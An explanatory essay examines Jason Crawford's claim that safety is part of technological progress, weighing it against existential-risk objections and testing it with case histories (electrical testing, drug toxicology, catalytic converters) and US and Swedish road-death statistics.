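# Safety improvements as products of technological progress

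## The claim and the dispute around it

Technology protects people from old dangers such as famine, infection, flood and fire, but it also creates new ones, from car crashes and factory accidents to toxic chemicals and radiation. Writers in the progress movement, who study and promote scientific, technological and economic progress, hold that the protection has far outweighed the harm, since people live much longer than their ancestors did and an hour of work or a mile of travel is much less likely to kill them. They credit this gain to technology and industry and expect more of both to bring more safety. Researchers on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, reply that people achieved this record by learning from accidents, and that they could not do the same with a technology powerful enough to destroy a civilization.

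Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, gives the fullest statement of the progress side. In *draft for comment towards a philosophy of safety*, an early version of his essay on the subject, he called safety "a part of progress, not something opposed to it". He treats it as one way a technology can improve, alongside speed, cost and power. On this view, a pressure valve makes a steam engine better in the same sense that burning less coal does. The idea belongs to "techno-humanism", a wider philosophy that Crawford sets out in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. Under this philosophy, science, technology and industry are good only because they promote human well-being, so a machine that kills its users fails by the movement's own standard.

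Crawford also argues that safety never comes by itself, whether the danger is a storm or a boiler, and that a society that stopped inventing would keep the hazards it already had. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, a chapter of the manifesto, he notes that almost every major city has suffered a great fire, partly because people until recently lit and heated their homes with open flames. Electricity could remove that danger, but exposed wiring and unsafe heaters at first made it worse, until insurers and engineers worked out standards for the equipment. A city that refused electricity would have avoided the bad wiring but still faced the fire risk from candles. Crawford takes the idea that all solutions create new problems from the physicist David Deutsch. He asks whether a new technology's problems are better to have than the ones it removed, and whether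 people can solve them in turn, which is mostly what the dispute over catastrophe is about.

### The argument in three premises

Crawford writes as an essayist and does not number his steps, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. Death rates have fallen over the long run.
2. Technological and industrial progress is the main cause of the fall.
3. The process that produced the fall will also work on the hazards of future technology.

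Therefore, safety is no general reason to slow progress.

Mortality statistics can settle whether death rates have fallen, but the answer depends on what the deaths are divided by. A *death rate* is the number of deaths divided either by the population or by a measure of *exposure*, the amount of a risky activity people do, such as miles driven or hours worked. Suppose that a country of one million people drives one billion miles in a year and 100 people die on its roads. A generation later, the population is the same, but people drive three billion miles and 150 die. Deaths per mile have halved, from 100 per billion to 50, but deaths per person have risen by half. Both figures are correct, so someone who reports only one can make the roads look safer or more dangerous. Crawford reports that deaths per motor vehicle were about twenty times as high in 1913 as they are today. That is a real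 improvement per car, but there were few cars in 1913, and dividing by the population would give a very different ratio.

Even when nobody disputes that deaths fell steeply, the cause still has to be established. Deaths per worker across the whole workforce drop when mines install better ventilation, but also when miners' children take office jobs. Deaths from an infection may fall because of a vaccine, sewers or better food. To credit technology, a historian needs further evidence, such as a fall that begins when a device or drug arrives, or a difference between places that adopted it and places that did not.

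Crawford rejects "techno-solutionism", the belief that every problem has a technological solution. He attributes safer roads to seat belts, airbags and divided highways together with driver's education, licensing and campaigns against drunk driving. His case histories of electrical testing, drug toxicology and the catalytic converter have the more modest aim of giving engineers back some of the credit that popular history gives to activists and lawmakers. Including social measures makes his account more believable, but it also makes his premise harder to test. If licensing laws count as progress, almost any gain in safety would count as a product of it. If they do not, someone has to work out how much of the improvement was due to engineers.

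The inference from past hazards to future ones has the least direct evidence. The records for roads, aviation, work and disease consist mostly of *everyday mortality*, meaning deaths from causes, such as car crashes, that recur every year in numbers large enough to count and compare. These hazards suit trial-and-error learning, in which people use something, observe its failures and correct their causes. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this kind of learning central to his defense of risk-taking.

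*Tail risk*, by contrast, is the risk from rare events so large that one of them can do more harm than many ordinary years combined. Suppose accidents at biological laboratories kill 100 people a year for 99 years, and in the hundredth year a virus escapes and kills a million. The average over the century is about 10,100 deaths a year, roughly a hundred times the average for the first 99 years. If the laboratories had cut deaths from ordinary accidents from 100 a year to 50, the improvement would have been real, but it would not by itself have shown whether the virus had become more or less likely to escape.

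Crawford concedes part of this. He writes that in the past, solutions often came only after a problem had become glaring. He finds that justifiable in a world where infections and fires were already killing people at high rates, but he does not want it to continue. The strongest form of his premise is therefore that the process itself has improved, because people now try to predict hazards and test for them before a technology spreads. The first cars had weak brakes and no seat belts, and their drivers took no exam. Self-driving cars have gone through long testing, and Crawford cites a study of the company Waymo that found 92 percent fewer injuries than with human drivers. His other example is genetic engineering. In 1974, scientists developing recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, called for a voluntary halt to experiments they thought hazardous,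 to last until experts could discuss the risks. The experts met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed on safety procedures.

These examples don't support the premise equally well. Waymo's cars have driven far enough for researchers to count and compare injuries, so the result concerns everyday harm, where the older process also worked. Before Asilomar, people feared a dangerous new pathogen, which is much closer to the case in dispute. But the absence of a disaster since then would be expected whether the precautions worked or the danger had been small all along.

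Crawford opposes treating danger as grounds for slowing technology across the board. He denies any tradeoff between safety and progress, since he counts safety as progress, but he accepts one between safety and speed, because drugs would reach the market sooner if nobody tested them. He can therefore still support delaying a particular drug or pausing a particular class of experiment. He also allows that a society may be careless about major risks and fussy about minor ones at the same time.

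### Steering and speed

Existential-risk researchers can accept the fall in everyday deaths, and many regard the Industrial Revolution as very good for human welfare. They object to the extrapolation, an objection that depends on a distinction between two sizes of disaster. A *global catastrophe* kills a substantial share of humanity but leaves survivors able to recover and learn, as a pandemic that killed one person in five might. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential; the simplest case would be a pandemic that killed everyone. Nobody survives an extinction to learn from it, a point the philosopher Nick Bostrom put at the center of the field.

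In 2021 Crawford tried to show where the two sides disagree by picturing humanity in a car on the highway of progress. Both sides think the trip is good and want to go faster, provided the car does not crash. The existential-risk researchers believe the car is out of control, so the driver needs a better grip on the wheel before accelerating and should perhaps slow down. The progress movement believes the car is already losing speed and puts most of its effort into regaining it, with better steering as a second priority.

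Crawford also asked what the other side would refuse to sacrifice for safety. He argued that if faster progress could end poverty a century earlier, failing to do so would itself come close to a global catastrophe. He suspected that some risk researchers would accept that failure for a slight reduction in the chance of extinction.

The answer depends partly on how long civilization lasts. After 500 years, a society growing 3 percent a year would be more than a hundred times richer than if it had grown 2 percent a year. That is an enormous gain if civilization lasts only a few centuries. If it could last millions of years, physical limits will end such growth fairly early in either case, and the faster society would only reach them sooner. Even a small change in the probability of surviving that long then matters more than the growth rate. Crawford distrusts such calculations because they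 multiply a very small probability by a very large number of people who do not yet exist.

He returned to the subject in an email exchange with Clara Collier, editor in chief of *Asterisk Magazine*, published there as *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024). "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and calculation, how to do the most good. Many existential-risk researchers belong to it, as does Collier. She is concerned with technologies that could arrive within a few decades. She is not a longtermist, and does not claim to know what the world will look like in a million years or to have good ways to change it.

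Crawford attributed much of the difference to method. In his description, effective altruists trust a model over their intuitions and feel obliged to attach a probability to any assertion. People in the progress movement are more likely to invoke Knightian uncertainty (after the economist Frank Knight), where there are too many unknowns for a numerical probability to mean much, and to refuse to give any figure for the chance that advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Collier shares some of his suspicion of such figures, which lump very different outcomes together and can create a false sense of rigor. But she rejects the idea that the question is unknowable, because most of the arguments start from existing technologies and look only years or decades ahead. Her reply also affects the argument from the safety record, since someone who declines to estimate the chance of disaster because there are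 too many unknowns has no firmer basis for believing that the usual process of finding and fixing faults will prevent one.

The two also disagreed about how easily progress stops. Crawford thinks effective altruists see it as almost unstoppable, so that all their efforts could at best gain a decade or two to prevent extinction. He considers it fragile, because most inventive periods in history were brief and only the Industrial Revolution kept going. The harm done by caution depends heavily on which view is right. A pause only delays inventions by the years it lasts if progress then resumes by itself, but otherwise all later inventions are lost, including those that would have saved lives.

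They came closer to agreeing on *differential technology development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protection comes first. Collier suspected that Crawford's position left society only a choice between progress and no progress. Crawford denied this and said that society can and should steer which technologies people create, which is more complicated than his analogy of a car with one accelerator. His doubts were practical, because he thought it was hard to know in advance which inventions would do more harm than good. Collier herself had given an example of this difficulty. When Bostrom introduced the idea, he thought that humanity might have to build advanced AI *faster*, as a defense against self-replicating nanotechnology.

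Effective altruists and the progress movement can support the same technology for different reasons. One example is far-UVC, ultraviolet light that could kill airborne germs in occupied rooms. Effective altruists like it as a defense against future pandemics, especially artificial ones. Collier predicted to friends that the progress movement would like it because ordinary respiratory disease lowers productivity, and about two days later Crawford posted that argument. Crawford also told Collier that he favors measures against tail risk even where they do nothing for everyday problems. "Risk is real, and reducing it is a crucial aspect of progress," he wrote. His examples were wastewater monitoring for new outbreaks, faster development of tests and vaccines, and SecureDNA, a project of the biologist Kevin Esvelt to make DNA synthesis safer.

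Crawford and Collier disagree about what to do while such protections are missing. Crawford wanted AI developers to test models before release and monitor them afterwards. He opposed licenses for large training runs and a new agency with the power to approve AI systems, and he complained that talk of steering was turning into calls to halt a whole field. Collier did not commit to a particular policy. She called the overregulation of American nuclear power a terrible mistake, but she thought competent regulators can be good for an industry and gave aviation as an example.

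Others on the risk side go further than she does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, proposed in 2026 that the United States and China cooperate to pause frontier AI research for a couple of years. He too presents the pause as a way to keep the benefits of growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he said in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, adding that anyone who wants the abundance has to avoid the risks that come with it.

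## Is safety a part of progress or a result of it?

Crawford's statement that safety is part of progress can be a definition, in which safer lives count as progress whatever caused them, or a causal claim that advances in technology and wealth make people safer. Crawford holds both views, but a death rate can be evidence only for or against the causal claim.

In *What is progress?*, on his blog The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford separates "progress in capabilities", people's growing power to do what they choose, from "progress in outcomes", which for a humanist means gains in human well-being. Safety is by definition an outcome. Suppose an inventor sells a heater that costs half as much as older ones but doubles the number of deaths from burns. Someone who holds only this definition can say that heating became cheaper and society became less safe. The burn deaths don't contradict this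 view, which doesn't imply that cheaper heating makes people safer. But Crawford also writes that if progress is destructive, it "hardly deserves the name". By that standard, the heater doesn't count as progress at all.

The causal claim can turn out to be false. In his exchange with Collier, Crawford described saving lives as "a natural consequence" of science, technology and economic growth. The heater is a small piece of evidence against that, but it doesn't refute the claim, because Crawford says only that greater capabilities lead to better outcomes on the whole. The claim would be much weaker if countries grew richer and more inventive for decades while their death rates stayed level, or if deaths fell just as fast in places that never adopted the new technology.

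The definition is still useful because it affects what counts as an improvement. Someone who measures the drug industry by the number of new drugs will see toxicity tests as slowing it down, while someone who measures it by health will see a better test as an improvement. But the choice of measure depends on values, and people's values differ. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative reserves "true progress" for gains that reach all members of society. It could deny that a safety device only the rich can afford is progress, while Crawford could call it progress, even if they agreed on all the facts about the device.

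An argument that switches between the two meanings of "progress" can seem valid when it isn't. For example, "Safety is part of progress, so faster progress will bring more safety" uses "progress" to mean well-being in the first half and technology and growth in the second. Supporting the conclusion requires evidence that technology and growth make people safer.

### Fires, poisons and smog

Three case histories in Crawford's manifesto provide some of this evidence. In each, a new product did harm, technical workers found a remedy, and a law or an insurer gave companies a reason to use it.

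When electric wiring was new, American fire insurers suffered heavy losses in buildings they had thought safe, and some people suspected arson. By the early 1890s, investigators had traced the fires to faulty products and bad installation. Insurers considered refusing to cover the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, where miles of new wiring ran through flammable plaster buildings. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorized history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the insurers brought in a young electrical engineer, William Merrill, and issued the policies at least partly because of his inspections. Insurers and some equipment makers then backed him in founding the testing laboratory that became UL.

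UL's engineers found out which products were dangerous. They tested wires by measuring their copper and rubber, bending and stretching them, and putting them in water to see whether current leaked. When they tested a toaster meant to sell for ten cents, flames enveloped it within six minutes. Insurers gave people a reason to care about the results. In 1899 the Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, a group that insured mills, told electricians to use only fittings on its approved lists unless they had special permission. Buyers also became willing to pay more for products with UL's label.

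Safety tests and the incentives to heed them worked much better together than either would have alone. The toaster's maker could have ignored the test and undercut more careful competitors if there had been no insurers or trusted label. Insurers could still have refused cover or raised premiums without the tests, but they would have had to learn which wires were safe by seeing which buildings burned down.

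The number of fires UL prevented is harder to establish. Crawford reports that by 1923 it had tested over 35,000 types of electrical appliances and was labeling more than half a billion items a year. Those figures measure UL's work, not its effect on fires, and Crawford relies heavily on Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923), whose copyright UL held. The evidence from the World's Fair is also mixed. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* reports that the fair avoided any major electrical fire, but twelve firemen died there in a fire at the Cold Storage Building, most of them when a smokestack collapsed. Investigators blamed the smokestack's design, which wiring inspections would not have corrected.

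With drugs, the legal duty to test for safety came before an adequate method of testing. In 1937 the American company Massengill sold an antibiotic dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, without testing the mixture for toxicity. More than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power to review a drug before it went on sale (Crawford, 2023). In 1938 Congress required companies to test new drugs for safety before selling them.

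FDA scientists spent about two decades working that out and published their guidelines in 1959. They advised researchers to find the LD50, the dose that kills half of the test animals, because experiments reproduce this dose most reliably. Researchers were to test at least three species, including one that was not a rodent. If the LD50s relative to body weight were of the same order of magnitude across species, researchers could assume a similar lethal dose for humans. Otherwise, they were to judge by how biologically similar the animals were to humans. If they knew too little to do that, they were to assume the lowest LD50 of any species tested.

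Two disasters show why people needed both the law and the method. Massengill could probably have caught the poison with a crude animal test, but no law required one. The makers of thalidomide, a tranquilizer, did test for toxicity and found that a fatal overdose was almost impossible. They promoted it as safe in pregnancy without testing that, and it harmed some 10,000 infants in Europe, many of whom died. The FDA kept it off the American market. FDA scientists wrote the 1959 guidelines, so their work was both technical and regulatory.

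A device for reducing smog existed before the law required cleaner cars. In 1954 Eugene Houdry, an engineer who had used catalysts to refine oil, demonstrated a small box of coated ceramic rods that turned combustible gases into carbon dioxide and water. Catalytic converters became standard on new American cars only in 1975, after California and the federal government had passed strict emission laws. Drivers had little reason to buy one earlier, because anyone who did so alone would have paid the full price and breathed almost the same air as before.

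But the law could not have cleaned the air without engineers. Carmakers first modified their engines, which helped but not enough to meet the 1975 limits. General Motors demonstrated two steam cars, which got less than about 10 miles per gallon and took minutes to warm up. Engineers needed years to find metals for the converter that could survive in exhaust and a structure that could hold them. In one early test, the engine sucked in the converter's pellets and broke. Nitrogen oxides were even harder to deal with, because removing them requires less oxygen in the exhaust than removing the other pollutants does. Carmakers solved this in 1981 with an oxygen sensor and a computer that kept air and fuel in balance.

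By the early 1980s, emissions of nitrogen oxides had fallen 76 percent from 1960s levels, and emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide had fallen 96 percent. Crawford also points out that ozone, which forms when sunlight acts on exhaust gases, has declined since the late 1960s despite more people and more driving. That decline began several years before the converter arrived, so the earlier engine modifications may have helped start it.

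### Dividing the credit

There is no single way to divide the credit for these gains between the technology and the law when each depends on the other. Seat belts are a simple example, if many drivers will wear them only when the law requires it. The figures below are invented road deaths per year for an imaginary country.

| | No law on wearing belts | Law on wearing belts |
|---|---|---|
| Cars without belts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
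| Cars with belts | 900 | 600 |

Belts and the law together reduce deaths from 1,000 to 600. Without the belts, deaths would return to 1,000, so the belts account for all 400 lives saved, or 100 percent. Without the law, deaths would rise to 900, so the law accounts for 300 lives, or 75 percent. The shares add up to 175 percent because both calculations count the 300 people who survived only because of the belts and the law together.

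A historian could make the shares add up to 100 percent by treating the measures as if they were introduced one at a time. If the belts come first, they save 100 lives and the law then saves 300. If the law comes first, it saves nobody, and the belts then save all 400. Averaging the two orders credits the belts with 250 lives and the law with 150, but the average is only a convention, and no evidence from the roads could show it was right.

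An engineer who says that belts saved 400 people and a campaigner who says that the law saved 300 can therefore both be correct. A more useful question is what a particular place lacks. A country where every car has belts but few people wear them needs a law or a campaign, while a country facing a new hazard that nobody knows how to control needs research. By the same reasoning, Crawford's three cases support the claim that technical work was necessary, but not that it would have been enough.

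### Whether law counts as progress

Crawford can answer that laws and insurers are progress too. In *What is progress?* he includes institutions, corporations and bureaucracy in his "progress in capabilities", which would make UL, the FDA and even the clean-air laws part of the progress that produces safety. As with driver licensing, the causal claim then becomes almost impossible to dispute. It also no longer supports his conclusion that safety is no general reason to slow progress, because a law that slowed a dangerous technology would itself be progress.

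Crawford's rejection of techno-solutionism answers a different criticism. *Technological Fixes*, in The Wilson Quarterly, summarizes the writer Evgeny Morozov's use of "solutionism" as the habit of inventing a problem, presenting it as urgent and offering technology as the fix. Ifri (2025), a French institute of international relations, objects that techno-solutionism gains its strength from the claim that it is the only viable path. Neither objection fits Crawford well, because the fires and the smog were real problems and he does not rely on technology alone.

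Crawford's case histories show that engineers deserve more credit than popular accounts give them, and he hopes these histories will ease a needless rivalry between engineers and reformers. But he chose three successes, so his cases cannot show how often a new technology's problems go unsolved. To test the causal claim, a researcher has to specify in advance which inventions count as the cause and record laws and campaigns separately, even though all three will share credit for some improvements.

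### Safety and speed

Crawford's account of trade-offs is easier to test. He argues that people must sacrifice safety for speed or lower cost only when they have reached the best combinations of the three that are technically possible. Economists call these combinations the Pareto frontier. Suppose a company's drug trials take eight years and catch 90 of every 100 dangerous drugs, but better-organized trials could catch the same 90 in six. The company can save two years without losing safety. Once it has reached six years, any further cut will let more dangerous drugs through, unless someone invents a better test. A new test that could catch 95 in five years would move the frontier and let the company make its trials both faster and safer.

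His example of such a shift is the light bulb, which was brighter and more convenient than an oil or gas lamp and also reduced the risk of fire. But he writes in his history of electricity that fires at first became more common. An invention can make a safer combination possible years before anyone works out the standards needed to achieve it.

Some delays in drug approval look like pure waste. Crawford cites a former FDA official whose team was ready to recommend approving a new form of insulin after four months in the early 1980s, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. This is one man's recollection, but the FDA itself has admitted to another kind of waste. Until 2013, it expected companies to check every item of data from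 a trial site against their own records. It then decided this was expensive and wasteful, according to *Risk-based regulation is vague regulation*, though many companies were slow to change.

Other delays come from gathering useful information. For drugs that people would take regularly, the 1959 guidelines called for a study lasting six months in dogs and a year in rats. Better administration cannot shorten a year of observation. A company could skip the study and sell the drug sooner, but it would know less about slow poisoning. Alternatively, scientists could look for a quicker test that reveals the same harm.

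People often do not know whether a delay is waste or protection. Since 1981, the FDA has required an ethics board to review all clinical trials of the products it regulates, according to the Institute for Progress. A book review on the blog Astral Codex Ten estimated that the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths per decade, and that it causes tens of thousands by blocking studies. A response later published on the blog called the subject "a largely data-free zone" and described a gene therapy developer that had no real problem with the boards.

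Slow approval can also be a safety problem. Omegaven, a nutritional fluid that helped prevent liver disease in infants, took fourteen years to get FDA approval, and by one estimate hundreds to thousands of babies died in the meantime. Crawford concludes from cases like this that the whole review-and-approval model is broken, and he suggests legal liability as one alternative. But the FDA was already reviewing new drugs before sale when it kept thalidomide off the American market. The 1938 law gave it 60 days to respond, after which approval was automatic. After thalidomide, Congress extended the period to 180 days and ended automatic approval. Crawford doubts that the earlier system overreached very far, since American mortality fell faster in the fifteen years or so after 1938 than at any other time in the century. His evidence is therefore stronger against slow review than against review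 itself.

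## Road deaths per mile and per person

In 1913 the United States had one motor vehicle for about every 77 people. By 2024 it had almost seven for every eight people. Over those years, driving became much safer per mile, but the average person also became far more likely to die in a car crash.

The deaths, vehicles and miles up to 2024 in the table below come from the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) projected the later figures in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) and *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The last column divides the deaths by the population.

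| Year | Deaths | Per 100,000 vehicles | Per 100 million miles | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 4,079 | 324 | 39.8 | 4.2 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 126 | 14.0 | 29.4 |
| 1970 | 53,816 | 50 | 4.85 | 26.2 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 13 | 1.19 | 11.5 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | – | 1.10 | 10.7 |
| First half of 2026 (estimate) | 16,750 | – | 1.02 | – |

Deaths per vehicle were about 25 times as high in 1913 as in 2024, roughly consistent with Crawford's figure of twenty. Deaths per mile fell by 97 percent. But an American in 2024 was nearly three times as likely to die in a motor vehicle crash as an American in 1913, when few people owned a car and most seldom rode in one.

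The oldest figures are the least certain. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, nobody estimated the miles driven before 1923, so the mileage for 1913 is presumably a later reconstruction. The council, a nonprofit, also counts more deaths than the government does, because it includes people who die more than 30 days after a crash and people killed in places such as driveways. Its count for 2024 is 42,789, about 9 percent more than NHTSA's. Neither problem changes the direction of the trend in any column.

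The columns diverge because deaths per person equal deaths per mile multiplied by miles per person. Between 1913 and 1937, deaths per mile fell by 65 percent, but driving rose from about 100 miles per person a year to about 2,100, so deaths per person rose sevenfold. Between 1937 and 1970, deaths per mile fell by another 65 percent while driving grew more slowly, to about 5,400 miles per person, and deaths per person fell by a tenth. Between 1970 and 2024, driving rose to about 9,600 miles per person, but deaths per mile fell fast enough to cut deaths per person by more than half.

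Smart Growth America, a group that campaigns for less car-dependent towns, calls the per-mile death rate misleading. It cites the transport writer David Zipper, who compared the rate to counting cancer deaths per cigarette smoked. The rate does have a real weakness, because longer commutes can kill more people without raising it. But the comparison is harsh, since driving, unlike smoking, gets people to work and to the doctor.

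The per-person rate is also flawed, because the 1913 column leaves out deaths from horses and trains, which cars partly replaced. A fair account of travel as a whole would include those deaths. Still, the per-person rate comes closer to measuring the car's effect on a society that adopted it, while the per-mile rate is more useful to someone about to take a trip. Crawford's first premise, that death rates have fallen over the long run, is true of American roads for the whole period if deaths are counted per mile, but only since the 1937 peak if they are counted per person.

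The death rate per mile has also stopped falling at times. It was 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 2014, rose to 1.38 in 2021 and was back to 1.10 in 2025, so eleven years of newer cars brought no net improvement. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, Americans drove 11 percent fewer miles than in 2019, but road deaths rose 7 percent. Cars had not become less safe in a year, so how people drove, or who was driving, must have changed.

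### What made driving safer

Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, made the most thorough attempt to measure what better vehicles contributed. Charles Kahane worked at NHTSA, which had spent decades estimating how much each device reduces the risk of death. He used the actual deaths in each year to calculate how many people would have died in the same crashes without any of the devices. NHTSA estimates that a front-seat lap-and-shoulder belt in a car reduces the risk of death by 45 percent. So if 55 belted drivers died, Kahane assumed that 100 would have died unbelted and credited the belts with saving 45 lives.

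By this method, safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. The yearly figure grew from 115 in 1960, when few people used even a lap belt, to 27,621 in 2012, when 86 percent of people wore belts and most vehicles had many other safety devices. According to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*, belts alone saved more than 330,000 people.

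Kahane's numbers also give a rough idea of how much of the decline was due to other causes. Occupants of cars and light trucks died at a rate of 4.26 per 100 million miles in 1960 and 0.82 in 2012, a fall of 81 percent. Without the vehicle technology that saved 27,621 people in 2012, that year's rate would have been about 1.86. This figure is slightly too high because a few of those saved were pedestrians or motorcyclists. Other causes therefore cut the rate by a little more than half, and vehicle technology cut the remaining rate by a little more than half.

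Kahane's total includes devices that carmakers fitted before any rule required them. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63 percent of the net benefits through 2019 to government requirements and the rest to voluntary action. (FMVSS are the federal vehicle safety standards, which began in 1968.) The split depends on assumptions about what carmakers would have done without a rule, and NHTSA was evaluating its own work. Insurers also pushed carmakers, much as they had pushed the makers of electrical goods. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety publishes crash-test ratings for car buyers and credits its tests with saving nearly 50,000 lives, 18,224 of them through the side-impact test it introduced in 2003.

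A device can also exist for years before every new car has it. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that in November 2026 NHTSA gave carmakers two more years to comply with its automatic emergency braking rule. The agency estimates that the rule would prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries once fully phased in.

For causes outside the vehicle, researchers have good studies of particular measures but nothing as comprehensive as Kahane's model. *Safety Effect of Roundabout Conversions in the United States* (Bhagwant Persaud and colleagues, 2001) compared crashes before and after 23 ordinary intersections became roundabouts. Crashes with injuries fell by about 80 percent, and crashes that killed or incapacitated someone fell by an estimated 90 percent. A roundabout makes drivers slow down and almost rules out hitting another car squarely in the side.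 But towns choose where to build roundabouts, so the gain at an average intersection could well be smaller.

Drunk driving has declined a great deal. In 1982 about 21,000 people died in crashes involving a driver over today's usual American alcohol limit, 48 percent of all road deaths. By 2024 the number was 11,904, or 30 percent. Over the same period, deaths in all other crashes rose from about 23,000 to 27,000, although people drove twice as far. Laws explain part of the decline. In a 2001 research review in the *American Journal of Preventive Medicine*, Ruth Shults and colleagues found that lowering the limit to 0.08 percent blood alcohol typically cut alcohol-related deaths by about 7 percent. Campaigns and changing attitudes probably contributed too, but their effects are much harder to measure because they have no starting date for a before-and-after comparison.

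Better emergency care lets people survive crashes that would once have killed them. Ellen MacKenzie and colleagues (2006), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared seriously injured patients at American trauma centers with similar patients at other hospitals. After adjustment for differences between the patients, 10.4 percent of those at trauma centers died within a year, compared with 13.8 percent of the others. The next gain may come from giving blood in the ambulance. NHTSA cites research in which transfusions before arrival at the hospital reduced deaths among patients with severe bleeding by 37 percent. Only some crash victims bleed that badly, so the effect on all road deaths would be much smaller.

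Adding these percentages would count some survivors more than once, just as the same saved life can be credited to both seat belts and seat belt laws.

### Do protected drivers take more risks?

Kahane's method assumes that the same crashes would have happened whatever protection the cars had. The economist Sam Peltzman had challenged that assumption in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that drivers want to arrive quickly as well as safely, so a device that makes crashes less dangerous gives them less reason to avoid fast or careless driving. They may then drive faster and lose some of the added safety. Economists call this *risk compensation*, or the Peltzman effect. It could be especially bad for pedestrians, who are exposed to the faster driving but not protected by the device.

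Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American road death rates from 1947 to 1965, before federal regulation, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young drivers. He used it to forecast death rates for 1966 to 1972 without the new rules. Engineering studies suggested that the devices the rules required should have saved roughly a fifth of the vehicle occupants who would otherwise have died, but total deaths were about what the model predicted. Fewer occupants died than it forecast, but more pedestrians did, and Peltzman concluded that riskier driving had offset the benefit almost completely.

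The FHWA series shows why this was plausible in 1975. Deaths per mile fell by about 2.5 percent a year from 1947 to 1965 and by almost the same from 1965 to 1972, so the overall trend showed no visible effect of regulation. But many cars on the road in 1972 were older than the rules, and most people did not wear the seat belts they had. From 1972 to 1992, as newer cars replaced old ones and states began to require belt use, the decline sped up to about 4.5 percent a year. Speed limits and drunk-driving laws changed too, so this doesn't isolate the effect of regulation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers always cancel out the benefits of safer cars.

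A complete offset would also require an implausible change in behavior. If a seat belt reduces a driver's risk of dying in a crash by 45 percent, she would have to crash 82 percent more often to be as likely to die as before. A partial offset is more plausible, particularly for a device that drivers notice and that helps them only a little.

Later studies of seat belts support, at most, a partial offset. Britain made front-seat belts compulsory in 1983, and belt use rose almost immediately, so the effect was unusually easy to see. Andrew Harvey and James Durbin (1986), in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, estimated that deaths fell by 18 percent among car drivers and 25 percent among front-seat passengers. But deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and rear-seat passengers were higher than their model predicted, as Peltzman would have expected. Because the study covers one change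 in one country, its results could partly reflect coincidence.

American states passed their seat belt laws in different years, which let Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compare many dates in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). They studied the changes in belt use that the laws caused, because simply comparing places with high and low belt use would mislead, since careful people may both wear belts and drive well. They found that more belt use reduced total deaths, with no significant increase in deaths among people outside the vehicles. But the benefit was well below the estimate NHTSA was using, so Kahane's total may be too high even if Peltzman was mostly wrong. This could happen if, for example, the people who ignore a belt law are also the most likely to crash.

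### Similar cars in Sweden

In 1970, Sweden had about 16 road deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 26 in the United States. By 2024, Sweden's rate had fallen by almost 90 percent, to 2 per 100,000, or about 210 deaths that year. The US rate had fallen by 56 percent, to 11.5.

Americans drive about twice as far per person as Swedes, which explains part of the gap. But Sweden also has fewer deaths per mile, at around 0.4 per 100 million miles, roughly a third of the American rate. If Americans had driven the same distance in 2024 but died at Sweden's rate per mile, there would have been about 13,000 deaths instead of 39,254. To match Sweden's rate per person, they would also have had to drive half as much.

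Vehicles can explain only a little of this. Americans buy more large pickups and SUVs, which are more dangerous to pedestrians, but carmakers sell belts, airbags and stability control in both countries. Roads and traffic rules differ more. In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted *Vision Zero*, the principle that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. Under it, road designers share responsibility for deaths, on the assumption that drivers will always make mistakes. Engineers converted many rural highways to a "2+1" layout, in which a steel cable separates oncoming traffic and a passing lane alternates between the two directions. Evaluations by the Swedish road research institute VTI found that deaths on these roads fell by roughly three-quarters. Sweden also uses speed cameras widely and has had a blood alcohol limit of 0.02 percent since 1990, a quarter of the limit in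 most American states.

Two rich countries with access to the same inventions ended up with death rates that differed by a factor of nearly six. This counts against the stronger reading of Crawford's second premise, that progress in technology is the main cause of falling death rates. Cable barriers are technology too, but not advanced technology, and the United States could have installed as many as it liked. In this comparison, political choices determined how much each country used of what invention had made possible.

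Wealth still affects road safety. The World Health Organization's *Global Status Report on Road Safety 2023* found that 92 percent of road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, which have about 60 percent of the world's vehicles. Many of those vehicles lack modern safety equipment, and many of the roads lack barriers and sidewalks. Economic growth helps countries pay for these improvements, but the United States became very rich without buying all the safety it could afford.

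### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars might avoid the crashes that seat belts and barriers only make less deadly. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* reports that in 2024 an alcohol-impaired driver was involved in 30 percent of American road deaths and speeding was a factor in 29 percent. Alcohol does not impair driving software, which engineers can also program to keep to the speed limit.

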